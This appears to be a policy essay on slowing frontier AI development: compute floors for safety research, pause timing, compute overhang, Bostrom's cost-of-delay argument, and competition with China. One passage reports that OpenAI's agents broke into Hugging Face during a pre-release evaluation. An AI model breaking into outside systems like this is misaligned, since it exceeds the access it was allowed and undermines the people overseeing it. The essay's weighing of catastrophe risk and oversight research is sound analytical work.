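The economist Li Gan's model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) predicts a much smaller slowdown. It builds on the AI Futures Project's example, in which the takeoff from fully automated coding to AI that beats top experts lasts 18 months at full speed. It also assumes that companies normally put half their computing power into capability research. By Gan's formula, cutting that share to 5 percent, as the 70 and 25 percent floors would, stretches the takeoff only to about 33 months. The same tenfold cut makes progress 25 times slower in the model of Li and colleagues.

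The models differ because research speed grows with the square root of computing power in Gan's, and more than proportionally with labour in the other. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which steadily undoes the cut. Until someone measures how research speed responds to effort, a government that sets compute floors won't know whether it will gain one year or several decades.

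Slower capability growth also doesn't guarantee that safety research keeps up. Li and colleagues give an example in which diversion prevents the explosion and almost the whole workforce eventually does oversight, meaning research on controlling and monitoring AI. They assume that new ideas become harder to find faster in oversight than in capability. Oversight then grows only about tenfold for every hundredfold rise in capability, so it falls further behind. The example doesn't show that this will happen, but it is a good reason to measure the productivity of safety research as well as its funding.

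### Early and late pauses

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government can promise both to keep the monthly danger below a limit and to delay no milestone by more than 12 months. The delay limit represents the lead over a foreign rival. Safety research accumulates knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. Without that knowledge, the final model's danwould be 57 times the danger limit. If all computing power went into safety research, the danger would halve every 2.9 months, so meeting the danger limit would take about 17 months of a takeoff that can last at most 30. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

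Where both are possible, Gan's main policy is to devote all computing power to safety first and then follow the normal path of development. At the lowest safety-research productivity for which he can guarantee that this works, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, but customers would get nothing for the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of learning would be enough, and customers would lose about 4 percent of five years' services.

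In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds a milder option. If customers gave up 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff, and the computing power this freed went to safety research, mostly early on, the risk would fall from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any milestone. If the risk started at 25 percent, it would fall to 14 percent. All these percentages start from the AI Futures Project's guesses about risk, so they are not evidence of how dangerous a takeoff would be.

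The best time for a pause depends on two opposing effects. If the pause comes later, researchers may learn more because they can study more capable systems, and what they learn has less time to go out of date. But a late pause can't undo the danger from earlier models. In Gan's full-speed example, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, felipecalerof argues that pauses do not give people the most time at the critical levels of capability, and prefers layered limits on computing power for research.

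Late pauses are hard to time. Under smooth acceleration, officials would have to act within a few months near the end, when capability is changing fastest. The AI Futures Project warns that a government that waits for full automation of coding may change its mind, or may not agree that coding has been fully automated until AI has also passed more dangerous milestones. Its writers disagree about whether to begin strong pacing now, but all support trying moderate limits immediately.

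### Lives lost while waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that delay also costs lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that was safe might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that success would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately then increases life expectancy if the chance p that it kills everyone satisfies

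(1 − p) · 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below about 97 percent. The comparison is with never building it. The choice between launching now and launching later gives a much more cautious answer. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5 percent of people die during a year's delay. Suppose a year of safety work would cut the risk from 20 to 15 percent. The chance of success rises from 80 to 85 percent, a gain of about 6 percent, so waiting is better. If the work would cut the risk only from 5 to 4 percent, the gain is about 1 percent and waiting costs more lives than it saves.

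In most of Bostrom's cases, the best delay is no more than a few years. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can test the finished system, so he often favours moving quickly to that point, then pausing for months or a few years before full use. Such a pause works only if the system stays under control while researchers study it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release, so much of the danger may arise before a pause at that stage.

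The 97 percent figure also depends on Bostrom's moral assumptions. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33 percent. Many people would also refuse to risk their remaining 40 years for a small chance of 1,400, and Bostrom's later versions allow for this. The largest omission is future generations, whom he deliberately leaves for other work. If their lives count, extinction is far worse than a delay, and much longer waits can be justified. Even so, his argument shows that delay does real harm, and anyone proposing a plan that takes a decade should show that its later years still reduce the risk enough to justify the wait.

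### Progress stored up during a pause

The main practical objection to slowing down is that a pause may only postpone progress and then release it all at once. If companies keep buying chips while they can't train better models, they will have far more computing power when the pause ends, a reserve that writers on AI call an "overhang".

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* builds this into a case for moving early, which it reconstructs from OpenAI's public statements and does not fully accept. On this view, a gradual takeoff is safer than a sudden one because each generation of systems helps people control the next. It is also more likely if it begins early, before large reserves of chips build up and while only a few companies have to cooperate. A month during the takeoff is also worth more than a month before it, because researchers can study powerful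 systems directly once it has begun.

One commenter estimated that a pause would gain about six months now but lose three months later. On those numbers, the pause helps only if a later month is less than twice as valuable as a present one. Another commenter thought that time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for safety research, which would make the pause a net loss.

Gan's model gives a similar trade-off. Suppose companies stop capability research for a year at the start of the takeoff and then go back to using half their computing power for it. Their computing power has quadrupled by then, so the takeoff lasts about 11 months instead of 18. The pause adds a year but shortens the takeoff by almost seven months. If they instead resume with an eighth of their computing power, the takeoff still lasts 18 months. A law that imposes a pause should therefore also limit how fast research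 can resume.

Plan A would store up much more. Under the agreement, software progress pauses around 2030, while computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses the planners' estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks. In 2040, it would take less than a day. Companies would also have to publish new algorithms, including those the agreement banned them from using, so a cheater could adopt them all immediately.

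To deter cheating, the planners would put American data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. If either country cheated, the other would destroy its data centres. Forethought doubts that leaders would carry out this threat, because they would have to expect retaliation and might wreck most of both economies. Forethought's writer leans towards starting with the opposite policy, which freezes chip production and lets software improve slowly. That leaves less in reserve, and governments could allow more chips later much more easily than they could destroy existing ones. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and small, efficient models may be harder to understand than large ones.

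*Plan A by AI 2040*, a forum post, replies that a faster explosion isn't necessarily more dangerous, because people would start it knowing more about how to control AI. That may be true if the explosion begins after ten years of successful safety research, but the argument is much less convincing if it begins because a country has cheated, when everyone would be in a hurry.

The strength of the objection varies with the shape of progress:

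- **Smooth acceleration.** Stored computing power steepens the curve after a pause, but regulators can limit this by controlling the restart. Early progress also gives researchers intermediate systems to study, so the case for moving early is reasonable as long as someone is able to slow the later stages.
- **Repeated jumps.** A pause during a plateau gives people little new to study, and the stored chips let researchers get through the next stall faster. A pause just after a jump is far more useful. In the 64-fold example with three responses, an eight-month pause after the first jump would let a single team finish all three before the second.
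- **A single threshold.** If one missing idea is holding AI back, hardware growth makes the eventual jump larger, as Yudkowsky argued, so a pause on software alone is the worst combination. But moving quickly with today's methods doesn't use up the reserve either, because those methods lack the missing piece. Limiting chips would help most.

A pause that also limits hardware, or at least the restart, therefore does better than a simple pause under all three. But it would also leave customers and other sciences with fewer chips.

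### Competition between companies and with China

In Gan's racing model, three companies get through the takeoff in 18 months, while a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 4 percent. Each company races because it could win the market by arriving first, while a catastrophe would harm all of them. If one company slows alone, its rivals only partly match the slowdown. By Gan's formula, however, a 69-month takeoff requires cutting capability research to less than 0.1 percent of computing power, which is close to a ban. The joint payoff also includes only the companies' interests, not what their customers would lose.

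On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

A rule that binds every American company would not bind Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. Slowing down could even lengthen the lead at the most dangerous stage if companies used the time to protect their models from theft. But the United States can use up its lead only once, so a year spent pausing while AI is still fairly safe would not be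 available later. A domestic pause can't replace an agreement with China if the danger lasts longer than the lead.

An agreement has its own risks for the United States. Forethought points out that Plan A would bring China close to the American level in chips and algorithms, so China would be in a much stronger position if the agreement failed. This gain is also China's main reason to sign, so better terms for the United States would make the agreement less likely.

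Compliance is easier to check within a country than between countries. Auditors with the same access as employees could check how domestic companies use their computing power, and whistleblowers could report hidden training. Between countries, inspectors would need the verification technology that IFP wants to develop, which would have to work even when a government tries to defeat it.

### Misuse of the power to slow rivals

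Chan and colleagues worry that a government could slow every company except a favoured one. The AI Futures Project considers compute floors harder to abuse in this way than risk assessments, because the same percentages apply to everyone and an auditor can check them. An assessor who exaggerated the risk at a company the government disliked would be much harder to catch.

Equal percentages can still favour some companies. A new laboratory with no customers could not spend 70 percent of its computing power on serving them, so the rule would protect established companies from competition. An exemption for small laboratories would help, as long as it ended well before they reached the frontier. Fist and colleagues reject any new regulatory system likely to concentrate power in a few companies, as a badly designed floor would.

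Critics also fear that chip controls would lead to surveillance of ordinary computer users. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers that a secret project would need 5 to 10 percent of all the computers in the world, which no government could gather unnoticed. This argument is convincing for the next few years, but it weakens as methods improve and the same training needs fewer machines. However, Plan A allows for limits on consumer chips, or changes to their design, if production approaches about twice today's level.

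Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. An exemption for national security could move AI research into the military, where outsiders see less of it. A temporary ban could become permanent, and a pause that came too early could make people unwilling to accept one later. A trial with a small safety share, such as the 5 to 20 percent the AI Futures Project suggests, carries much less of these risks than a full pause. It would also give companies a published standard to cite if officials tried to single one of them out.
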